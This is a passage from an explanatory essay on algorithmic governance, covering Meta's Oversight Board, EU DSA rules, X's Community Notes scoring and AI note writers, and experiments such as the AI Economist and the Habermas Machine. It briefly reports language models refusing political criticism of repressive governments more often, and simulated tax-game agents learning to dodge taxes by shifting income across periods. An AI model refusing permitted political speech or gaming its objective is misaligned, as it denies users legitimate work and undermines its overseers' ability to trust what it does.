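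Some of the Board's recommendations have changed how Meta treats very large numbers of posts. Meta began labelling content that AI had created or altered, instead of removing more of it. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, credits the Board with clearer notices to users whose posts Meta removes after a government complaint. Nearly everyone whose post Meta restricts under local law now gets a notice, which makes these decisions easier to contest.

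The Board has also examined Meta's use of automation. In a case about a recording that supposedly caught two politicians in Iraqi Kurdistan discussing how to rig an election, Meta closed a user's report without human review. Engadget's *The Oversight Board calls Meta's uneven AI moderation 'incoherent and unjustifiable'* quotes the Board's criticism of Meta for not automatically labeling every copy of the same manipulated media. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake it had left up, because the video contained hate speech against refugees. The Board thus faults Meta for errors in both directions, which sending more posts to automatic removal would not fix.

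In 2026 the Board reviewed a decision to disable an account for the first time. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that the Board found "serious questions" about due process. In July it published research on language models from several companies, including Meta. The models refused requests for political criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as requests for such criticism of governments considered more democratic, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026).

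### Single posts and whole systems

If Meta removed three million posts a day, an invented but plausible number, and 9% of the removals were wrong, it would make 270,000 mistakes a day. The Board decides dozens of cases a year. It overturns Meta in most of them, but it picks cases that look doubtful, so this rate is weak evidence of how often Meta is wrong. Users also can't ask the Board to review the ranking weights that put a post at the bottom of a feed. Critics therefore object that the Board gives a few people a careful hearing while software decides all the other cases.

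The Board answers that it uses single cases to examine "the design and function" of Meta's automated systems. The Colombian cartoon case, for example, revealed a fault that had affected hundreds of people. The Board's co-chair, Carozza, adds in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that continuous review keeps "meaningful human judgement" in moderation as machines do more of it. The Board can ask Meta questions that an ordinary user can't, and it publishes much of what it learns.

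But the Board can't compel Meta to act on what it learns about a system. The Board has recommended that Meta explain in clear language how its classifiers predict violations and how it sets their thresholds. The public needs this information to discuss the trade-off, but Meta is free to refuse the recommendation. After failures during Brazil's 2022 election, the Board also asked Meta to measure how well it protects elections and to publish the results.

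Four years later Meta still had no public measures of this kind, the Oversight Board (2026) said in October 2026. The statement followed two new mistakes by Meta. It had removed an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, a US protest movement against President Trump, ahead of the midterm elections, and in Brazil it had wrongly applied its fraud rules to the advertising accounts of President Lula, who was running for re-election. Meta blamed technical glitches for the No Kings removal, while critics alleged suppression (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*).

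The Board asked why No Kings had not been in the cross-check programme and why nobody had passed the Lula case to expert reviewers, but it did not accuse Meta of acting on purpose. Outsiders can't easily tell a glitch from a political decision without seeing how the system reached its result. Even after an honest mistake, a campaign can lose days that can't be recovered through a later ruling.

### What EU law adds

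The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms in the European Union since August 2023, gives users rights that Meta is legally required to respect. A platform that removes a post, shows it to fewer people or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons that names the rule and discloses any use of automation. It must also offer an internal complaint process that does not rely on software alone. A user who loses a complaint can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator.

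| | Oversight Board | Dispute bodies under the DSA | Risk assessments and audits under the DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Selected posts and, recently, accounts | Any eligible dispute over a removal, a suspension or reduced visibility | Ranking, moderation and advertising systems as a whole |
| Force | Rulings on posts bind Meta; recommendations do not | Not binding | The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover |
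| Who pays | Meta, through a trust | Mostly the platform | The platform |

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci counted 353 million statements of reasons from eight large social media platforms in the first 100 days of the EU's public database. They found that platforms filled in the forms inconsistently, which makes it hard to compare companies. Users can learn from a statement of reasons which rule the software applied, but the statement need not include the score or the threshold.

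According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Far fewer users take their disputes to the outside bodies, which reviewed a little over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, began with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust. Such bodies can hear many more cases than the Board, but platforms may ignore their rulings. In October 2025, the Commission provisionally found that Meta's internal appeals did not let users explain themselves or submit evidence.

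The DSA's most important difference from the Board is that it covers ranking. At least once a year, a very large platform has to assess how its systems, including the one that orders the feed, might harm elections, public debate or basic rights, and then reduce the risks. It must do the same before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. These requirements may help explain why Meta, according to the documents that Allyn and Bond saw, left decisions about products for EU users with its Irish headquarters when it automated risk reviews elsewhere. An outside auditor checks the platform's compliance every year, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor.

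The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets Meta choose the weights in its ranking formula, but the company must explain the main factors and offer a feed that does not use a profile of the user. Users in the EU can turn off personalised ranking, but they have no say in whether a comment counts for one like or fifteen in the feed that most other people see. The European Commission could still object to a ranking formula as a risk to elections, although its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data.

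## Community Notes on X: an open algorithm that decides which corrections are shown

X publishes the algorithm it uses to decide whether a correction appears under a post. Volunteers called contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The algorithm turns these ratings into a score, and X shows the highest-scoring notes to everyone who sees the post. A note under a politician's post is a public claim that the politician misled readers, so X has to decide how many deserved corrections to hold back to avoid showing an unfair one.

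Twitter, as X was then called, started the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. It wanted users, instead of the company, to judge what was misleading. X uses a method called bridging, which favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. With a simpler majority vote, a large or well-organised political camp could win every time. Anyone can apply to join. According to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, new contributors start by rating notes and can write their own once they have helped five notes reach a verdict.

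### How the algorithm scores a note

The core model predicts each rating from four terms:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model has no data on anyone's politics. It finds the values that best fit all past ratings, so contributors who tend to rate alike get similar viewpoints. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that, in practice, negative viewpoints go with left-leaning rating patterns and positive ones with right-leaning patterns. The last term accounts for any support that a rater's viewpoint would predict, and the note's helpfulness is the support that remains.

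According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X currently shows a note only if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other checks.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and they have viewpoints of either +1 or −1. If the +1 side rates a note 1 and the −1 side rates it 0, the model has to satisfy two equations:

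1 = 0.2 + helpfulness + note's viewpoint

0 = 0.2 + helpfulness − note's viewpoint

Adding them gives a helpfulness of 0.3, which is too low. The table compares this note with two others:

| | Average rating from the +1 side | Average rating from the −1 side | Note's viewpoint | Helpfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Hidden |
| Note B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Shown |
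| Note C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.55 | Shown |

In this simplified model, the size of each side does not affect a note's score. If 90 of 100 raters were on the +1 side, note A would have an average rating of 0.9 but would still score 0.3. Note C passes although half of the −1 side rejects it, so the rule requires some support from both sides but not unanimity.

The real model also includes regularisation, a penalty on large values that keeps a few ratings from having too much influence. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the model attributes support to viewpoint where it can. Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. After *k* ratings, note B would therefore score about 0.8 × *k* / (*k* + 9), which reaches 0.40 at nine ratings. Note C would need 24 ratings to reach the same score.

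Laprevotte examined about 530,000 hidden notes that failed only the core model's helpfulness condition and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Since November 2025, X has also run a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. According to a public comment to Meta's Oversight Board, X made this change in response to criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

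Another of X's value choices was to design the model to place everyone on a single line, although people may agree about taxes and disagree about vaccines or a foreign war. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of how contributors divide, reports that X keeps one dimension to avoid fitting the model to noise, and that X expects to add more as the data grow. Until then, the model may count a note as a point of agreement even if it divides people along another line.

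### Accuracy, reach and delay

Agreement between opposing sides is a proxy for whether a note is correct and useful. It works well on at least one subject. In a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, Allen and co-authors judged 97% entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Vaccine claims can usually be checked against medical research, so the figure may not hold for notes about a rumour that is two hours old.

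Notes also slow the spread of the posts they correct. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,074 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X showed a note on 6,753 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a comparison from posts that had no visible note and had been spreading in the same way. Once a note appeared, a post gained 45.7% fewer reposts and 14.0% fewer views than expected over the next two days.

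Over a post's whole life, the reduction in reposts was only 11.4%. Together, the two figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared. Laprevotte cites an average delay of 26 hours between a post and its note. Professional fact-checkers are often slower. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* that X was working on alerts for people who had liked, replied to or reposted a post before it received a note. These alerts could reach some of the early audience, but only if a note eventually appears.

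Most notes never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that X had displayed 10.0% of 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. Laprevotte's figures show about the same share for notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. Many of the hidden notes are bad or unnecessary, so the low share doesn't by itself show that the system is failing. But in 2024 the CCDH, which campaigns against online hate, found that X was not showing 74% of the accurate notes in its sample.

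A displayed note can later disappear, because X keeps recalculating its score for two weeks. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared. Notes received many more ratings once they became visible. Contributors who usually agreed with the note's writer gave it more support, while those who usually disagreed voted it down. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by influential users.

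### True notes that one side rejects

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated one group of candidates sixty seconds before the group that included Pratt, and someone took a screenshot in between. Pratt received 21,870 votes in the two updates, more than either main rival. The US attorney in Los Angeles, who serves under President Trump, reviewed the county's records and called the claim false. Elon Musk, who owns X, boosted accounts making the claim.

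In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, Renée DiResta, who studies online rumours, found 60 notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. Of these notes, 51 correctly explained that the claim was false, but X showed none of them. Nearly all had plenty of ratings but no agreement between the two sides, like note A in the example.

DiResta concludes that a committed political group can veto a basic fact-check. This is right, but the same veto also blocks false notes. Eight of the 60 notes argued that the claim was true, and X did not show those either. The model uses only the ratings, and a true note that one side rejects can get the same ratings as a false note that one side likes. A lower threshold would let through more of both. That would have helped in Los Angeles, because accurate notes far outnumbered false ones, but on another rumour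 false notes could outnumber accurate ones.

X has in effect decided that showing a partisan note is worse than leaving a false claim uncorrected. That is defensible for a programme that depends mainly on the trust of people who distrust professional fact-checkers. But the false claims left uncorrected are mostly on subjects where one side benefits from the falsehood, such as elections, and much less often about scams or miracle cures. An ordinary reader who sees no note also can't tell whether nobody objected or 51 people did.

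Better wording can win over some opponents. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of notes from September 2025 to March 2026, found that X showed 5.7% of political notes written by people but 15.8% of those written by AI. Raters were less likely to call the AI notes biased or speculative. But the effect has limits, since AI wrote 13 of the Los Angeles notes entirely and these were no more successful than the others.

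### Coordinated raters

People can also use a veto to protect their own posts. The Columbia Journalism Review found a Telegram channel that had asked its subscribers to vote down a note on its X post about Jacqueline Kennedy. In simulations by Truong and co-authors, which Laprevotte cites, a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes it targeted.

Getting a bad note published is harder than suppressing a note, because attackers need apparent support from both sides. In Laprevotte's tests of the current system, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of its targets, while five accounts together could promote only 4.0% of theirs. However, Selvam and co-authors, some of them X employees, showed in 2026 that attackers can build a false rating history to pass as members of the other side.

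In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose giving more weight to reliable raters, because the current model gives every rater equal influence once it has accounted for viewpoint. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings from both sides are at least as strong as those of at least five notes that X has already shown. On 857,256 past notes, this rule would have added 35,945 to the ones X published. It would also have cut a single account's success rate at suppressing notes from 24.4% to 5.6%, but five accounts could then have promoted 17.7% of the notes they targeted. To choose between these rules, X has to decide whether suppressing a correction or planting one does more harm.

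### AI note writers

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) set out the plan, in which both people and language models would write notes but only people would rate them. To be admitted, an AI writer must pass automated tests on 50 trial notes, which check for working links, abuse and opinion. X then bases the writer's daily limit on its record. A writer with a score (successful notes minus rejected ones) of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a score of 20% may submit 500.

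The AI writers have done well with raters. R Street Institute found that X showed 18.0% of the notes written by AI, compared with 8.9% of those written by people. The comparison favours the AI writers because they work mainly on posts that users have already marked as doubtful. Their most common fault was correcting jokes or rhetorical remarks. Raters gave "note not needed" as a reason in half of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes.

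Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison by running their own AI writer for three months and comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI notes had usually arrived later and received fewer than half as many ratings. When the researchers counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 to 0.18). Raters in the political centre favoured the AI notes over the human ones by about 10 percentage points. This advantage shrank towards both extremes, and faster on the right, so AI writers help least with the raters whose agreement is hardest to get.

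By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator, which described the operators as hobbyists and researchers. In September, X's team disclosed that it ran the largest AI writer. Miller and colleagues call it the Community Writer and report that it produced 52% of the notes X showed in June. Its six accounts wrote 55% of the notes shown in September, according to DiResta and two co-authors in *Briefing* (2026). X now writes most of the corrections its users see, although it set up the programme so that it would not be the one correcting them.

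Miller and colleagues answer that the Community Writer uses only the public interface, obeys the same quotas and needs the same human approval as any other writer. They add that AI has increased the number of notes shown by 86%, and that no person had proposed a note for 42% of the posts with a visible note. But raters can choose only among proposed notes, and X has advantages in proposing them. It drafted about 240,000 notes in June to get roughly 3,600 shown, which no volunteer could easily afford to do. DiResta, who built a note-writing bot for the 2026 midterms, reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that many official election websites block bots and that outsiders must pay X to search its posts.

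The Community Writer also selects which posts not to write notes for. One of its models predicts how likely a post is to end up with a visible note, and the writer skips most of the low-scoring posts in the largest feed. Another model deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after three ratings. Both save volunteers' time, but they probably also steer the writer away from claims like the one in Los Angeles, because past notes on such claims have rarely won agreement.

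Since February 2026, X's language model Grok has also drafted "collaborative notes", which contributors improve through ratings and suggestions, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes. On the original viral post about the Los Angeles count, an early draft confirmed that the screenshot was real but did not identify the claim as false. Raters did not approve that draft, and later versions corrected the error.

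### Meta's version

Meta adopted X's published algorithm in 2025, when it ended professional fact-checking in the United States. Meta applies the same basic rule, that people who have disagreed in the past must agree that a note is helpful. According to Meta's request to the Oversight Board for advice on Community Notes (2025), each note must include one link to a source, and contributors can't add notes to advertisements. A misleading campaign advert therefore can't receive a note, even if every contributor would agree on the correction.

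Meta published only 6% of proposed notes, according to Laprevotte, who cites a March 2026 Oversight Board opinion on whether to extend the programme to other countries. The low figure could reflect a stricter threshold, worse notes or too few raters. Outsiders can't find out which, because Meta's version is closed. The 2026 midterms were the first national US vote under the new system. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that contributors added notes to politicians' posts but behaved differently from professional fact-checkers.

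### What outsiders can check, and what they can change

X publishes its scoring code, the notes and the ratings. Its *Open-source code* page explains how to download the data and reproduce the scores with a single command, so a contributor who suspects X of hiding a note for political reasons can rerun the calculation. *Request a Note* (2025) did so, and 99.7% of its results matched the status X had given each note. No other system in the preceding cases allows such a test. Amsterdam's register entry left out the results of its pilot, and Meta judges its own precision.

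A matching result proves that X followed its formula, but not that 0.40 is the right threshold or that one dimension is enough. The public data also didn't reveal who ran the AI writers. R Street Institute analysed seven months of notes and still listed the operators' identities as unknown, and Indicator had the same data when it described them as hobbyists and researchers. Only X could disclose that it was the main author, and it did so about a year after it began allowing AI writers.

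X can also change the rules without anyone's consent. Contributors had no vote when it tightened thresholds, added a scoring model and opened the programme to AI. In 2024 X told outside programmers that it was more likely to accept their changes to the documentation than to the algorithm. Laprevotte designed a rule, tested it on real notes and published its weaknesses along with its benefits, and now hopes to work with X's team on adapting it, though X does not have to reply.

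## Experiments in which a model designs a tax rule or drafts a common position

X's algorithm chooses among corrections that others have written. Researchers have also given models larger political tasks, such as designing a rule for sharing a group's money or writing a statement that a divided group can accept. These experiments don't govern anyone, but the researchers had to write their value choices into a formula or a voting rule, so outsiders can see choices that agencies and companies often leave unstated.

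### A simulated economy with a tax-setter

Zheng, Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built a small simulated economy in *The AI Economist* (2020). Four workers move around a map, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses that earn coins. The least skilled worker gets 11.3 coins for a house and the most skilled gets 22.2. A neural network controls each worker and learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to maximise a score that rises with the worker's coins and falls with the work done.

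Another network sets the taxes by choosing a rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax periods. At the end of each period, the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and the tax-setter learn together because each affects what is best for the other. For example, a high rate brings in more money to share but may lead skilled workers to build fewer houses.

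The tax-setter also needs a goal, and Zheng and colleagues chose this one:

social welfare = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same wealth and 0 if one worker has everything. The researchers listed other possible goals, such as the sum of all workers' scores or the score of the poorest worker. Their method works with any of these goals, but people disagree about which is right.

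The trained tax-setter scored 16% higher on the chosen goal, equality multiplied by productivity, than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with an economy without taxes, equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower. Under this goal, a 1% loss of output is as bad as a 1% loss of equality. On these figures, someone who thinks a 1% loss of output is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a 1% loss of equality would prefer no taxes.

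*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the study, compared two goals, the original product and an average of workers' scores that gave more weight to those on low incomes. In an economy of ten workers, the two goals led to different tax schedules. Among existing taxes, the Saez formula always beat a version of the US federal schedule on the weighted average, but the federal schedule often did better on the product.

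Zheng and colleagues could not give an intuitive explanation of the tax schedules their system produced. A finance minister who adopted one would struggle to tell taxpayers why people on middle incomes paid a higher marginal rate than some richer people.

The simulated workers learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one period and little in the next, which the researchers had not programmed them to do. Paid online participants behaved differently, and some blocked others from reaching wood and stone. The researchers had to remove trading from these tests because they could not make it easy enough to use. The AI schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and better on a measure that favoured poorer players.

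The researchers did not endorse their tax schedules for real use. They repeated this in a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which they called a proof of concept. They also warned that someone could manipulate a larger version to increase inequality and then present the policy as an AI system's finding. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a large language model to set taxes and reports better results than the Saez formula in its own simulation.

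### A payout rule designed to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a model at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to design a rule for sharing money that the people affected would vote for. They used this approach to try to avoid choosing the goal themselves.

The experiment used a game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive an equal amount each, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. Players who end up with more coins earn more real money.

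The researchers compared the model's rule with three standard ones. A strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. A libertarian rule returns each player's own contribution plus the 60% growth. A liberal egalitarian rule looks at the fraction of their coins that players gave, so that a poor player who gives everything gets more than a rich player who gives a little:

payout = fund × player's fraction / sum of all players' fractions

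In this invented round, the players contribute 9 coins, which grow to 14.4:

| Player | Coins received | Coins contributed | Strict egalitarian payout | Libertarian payout | Liberal egalitarian payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 3 (30%) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 (100%) | 3.6 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Cara | 4 | 2 (50%) | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Dan | 4 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, Dan finishes with 7.6 coins, including the 4 he kept, while Ben, who gave everything, has 3.6. People in the real games soon noticed this, and contributions fell from round to round. The libertarian rule rewards giving, but it leaves Ann with 11.8 coins, far more than anyone else. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, Ann gets back less than she put in. In the experiments, poorer players raised their contributions under this rule, but rich players did not.

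To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues first collected games played by about 4,000 people. They used these games to train virtual players, neural networks that imitate how people contribute. In the early games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to the coins they had received, so the virtual players voted mainly on that basis.

Another network then learned to calculate each player's share of the fund from the players' coins and contributions. Training over many thousands of simulated games adjusted the network to win more virtual votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other standard rules in a simulated tournament.

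Under the voting model, the network could win more votes by favouring poorer players. One extra coin is a quarter of what Ben received but only a tenth of what Ann received, so it does more to win Ben's vote. There are also three poorer players, and Ann is the only richer one.

The resulting rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. In the invented round, Ann would lose nearly all of her 3 coins. The researchers then had 2,508 new people play under the AI rule and one of the standard rules and vote for the one they wanted to play again:

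| Coins received by the four players | AI rule's vote against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8% | 62.1% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3% | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7% | 59.9% | 64.5% |
| All games | 66.2% | 60.8% | 54.5% |

The AI rule clearly beat the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small, and the vote counts for the five rows add up to 53.8%, slightly less than the published total. In the most unequal games, most people preferred the liberal egalitarian rule, but the difference was not statistically reliable when the researchers combined the two most unequal conditions.

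The AI rule also beat human referees, with 63.3% of the vote. The 61 referees were former players who had trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for each vote. They tended to give too little to poor players who had contributed generously. However, they had practised on only a few games, while the network had trained on a huge number.

### What the majority can do to the rich player

Koster and colleagues trained another rule on simulated players who pursued their own gain. In unequal games, this rule gave nearly all the money to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left the poorer players worse off too. When 736 people compared the two rules, 57.2% of the votes went to the one trained on human behaviour.

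The rich player had some protection against the majority because the others needed that player's contributions, but a minority that the majority does not depend on would have none. The winning rule also treats a low contribution as a choice, which it always is in the game. In a real economy, some people contribute little because they are ill or cannot find work, and a rule that paid them almost nothing would be cruel.

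The researchers acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less serious in their game, where the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, and suggest that designers could change the model's goal to include protections for particular groups. They also reject "AI government" and want elected people to decide whether to use any rule that a model proposes.

The researchers present their method as a way to avoid choosing a goal themselves. But they still chose the voters, who were paid online participants in Britain and the United States, and the rules that the AI rule had to beat. In a survey after the vote, the strongest predictor of players' choices was which rule they thought would earn them more. The votes are therefore better evidence of what players expected to gain than of what they considered fair.

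### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

A vote between two payout rules gives people no chance to explain their views or hear a reason to change them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system to help with this, also at DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works as follows:

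1. About five people each privately write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
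5. The people rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
6. Each person writes a critique of it. The system drafts revised statements, the group votes again, and everyone chooses between the original and the revised winner.

The participants never speak to one another, and each question takes about 15 minutes. In the usual version, the model writes 64 statements and rejects 60 of them before participants see the remaining four at step 5. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers people's preferences at this stage instead of asking for them. If it misreads someone's opinion, the group may never see a statement that person would have liked.

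The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups each compared the system's statement with one written by a human mediator, and people preferred the system's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, but they were trained and could earn a bonus for each win. The system's statements were longer, which helped their ratings, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

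Outside judges found the system's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The article's summary also reports greater "perceived fairness", but the judges' ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

### Changes in agreement

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20. The score rose by about 8 points on average after people used the system. In the first set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

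Other groups only read and rated one another's opinions, and their agreement did not change. Learning what others thought was therefore not enough to increase agreement. But groups also converged when the human mediator's statement had won, so the effect may come from having a mediator, whether human or AI.

The study's closest equivalent to a field test was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused these shifts. However, everyone in the assembly used the system, so the results cannot show how opinions would have moved in an ordinary discussion.

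The assembly also lacked the expert witnesses who normally take part in such events. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine does nothing to inform participants and relies on them already knowing the subject. Tessler and colleagues accept this limit. The system does not check facts, so a misinformed group may produce a misinformed common statement.

### Whether the minority gets its share

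The researchers measured minorities' influence by using a model that turns text into numbers to estimate how far each statement leaned towards each side. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so their critiques had some effect. Still, people moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

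These are averages, so a particular group could still fare badly. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that the voting rule itself leaves minorities unprotected. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares candidate statements in pairs. If a majority prefers one statement to each of the others, that statement wins, however much the minority dislikes it.

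Chooi and colleagues describe a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If six of ten people slightly prefer the insulting statement and the other four hate it, the insulting statement beats each neutral one six votes to four, so the Schulze method selects it as the common position.

They propose giving each group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the other candidates:

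share of candidates they prefer > 1 − group's share of the voters

The four people are 40% of the voters, so they can block the insult if they prefer more than 60% of the candidates to it. They prefer 99%, so they can block it. Even one person out of ten could block the insult, but one person could not block a statement merely for being average, because that person would have to prefer more than 90% of the candidates to it.

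In tests with preferences simulated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that sizeable minorities would have blocked. The veto also has a weakness, since its strength depends on which candidate statements the model writes. If 99 of the 100 statements were insulting, the four people could no longer block any of them by preferring the single neutral statement. Whoever configures the model therefore has power over the vote before anyone ranks a statement. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would have to find the source of the candidate statements broadly acceptable.

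In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) also note that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more influence, and that tests of an earlier version of the system included a rule that considered only the most dissatisfied person. They add that the prediction step can be unfair even if the count is fair, because language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. Those people would then have less influence on which statements reach the group. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct the predictions of their preferences.

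### Is agreement the right goal?

Other critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that the system is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that such tools take the politics out of political questions. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, calls the results sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate.

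Tessler and colleagues (2024) reply that a group statement need not express a single view. It can describe a range of opinions, and people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This is a reasonable defence, but the training still rewarded the system for winning approval. A town divided over a new road may learn more from a clear account of the dispute than from a paragraph everyone can accept. The designers could just as easily prompt a language model to describe disagreements as common ground.

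The goal becomes harder to defend as groups grow, because the easiest way to write a statement that pleases a thousand people is to say very little. Tessler and colleagues raise this problem in the 2026 paper and suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would draft a statement for each table. It would then combine the statements in groups of ten, and combine the ten resulting statements into one. People could check the result at each stage, which would be much easier than checking a summary of a thousand opinions.

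Under this plan, the outcome could depend on how people are seated. If each stage simply adopted the majority's position, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000, could decide the result. The Habermas Machine drafts compromises, so the danger is probably smaller, but an organiser would still need a fair way to assign seats.

### Who is willing to take part

The people in these experiments had agreed to use the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people said they were less willing to take part in deliberation with AI than in deliberation run by humans, and that they expected the discussion to be worse. This "AI penalty" was larger among people who were sceptical about AI's role in society.

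Most people in the survey had probably never taken part in an AI-mediated discussion, while participants in the experiments were judging statements they had just read. This difference may explain why the survey result appears to contradict the finding that participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. People may like AI mediation more once they have tried it, although neither study tested this.

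The first impression still matters because it affects who takes part. If sceptics stay away, even a carefully weighted voting rule will count only the opinions of people who are comfortable with AI. This could happen even if a public body invites a representative sample. It could offer a human mediator to those who want one, but that would reduce the savings in time and money.

### Agents that deliberate for their users

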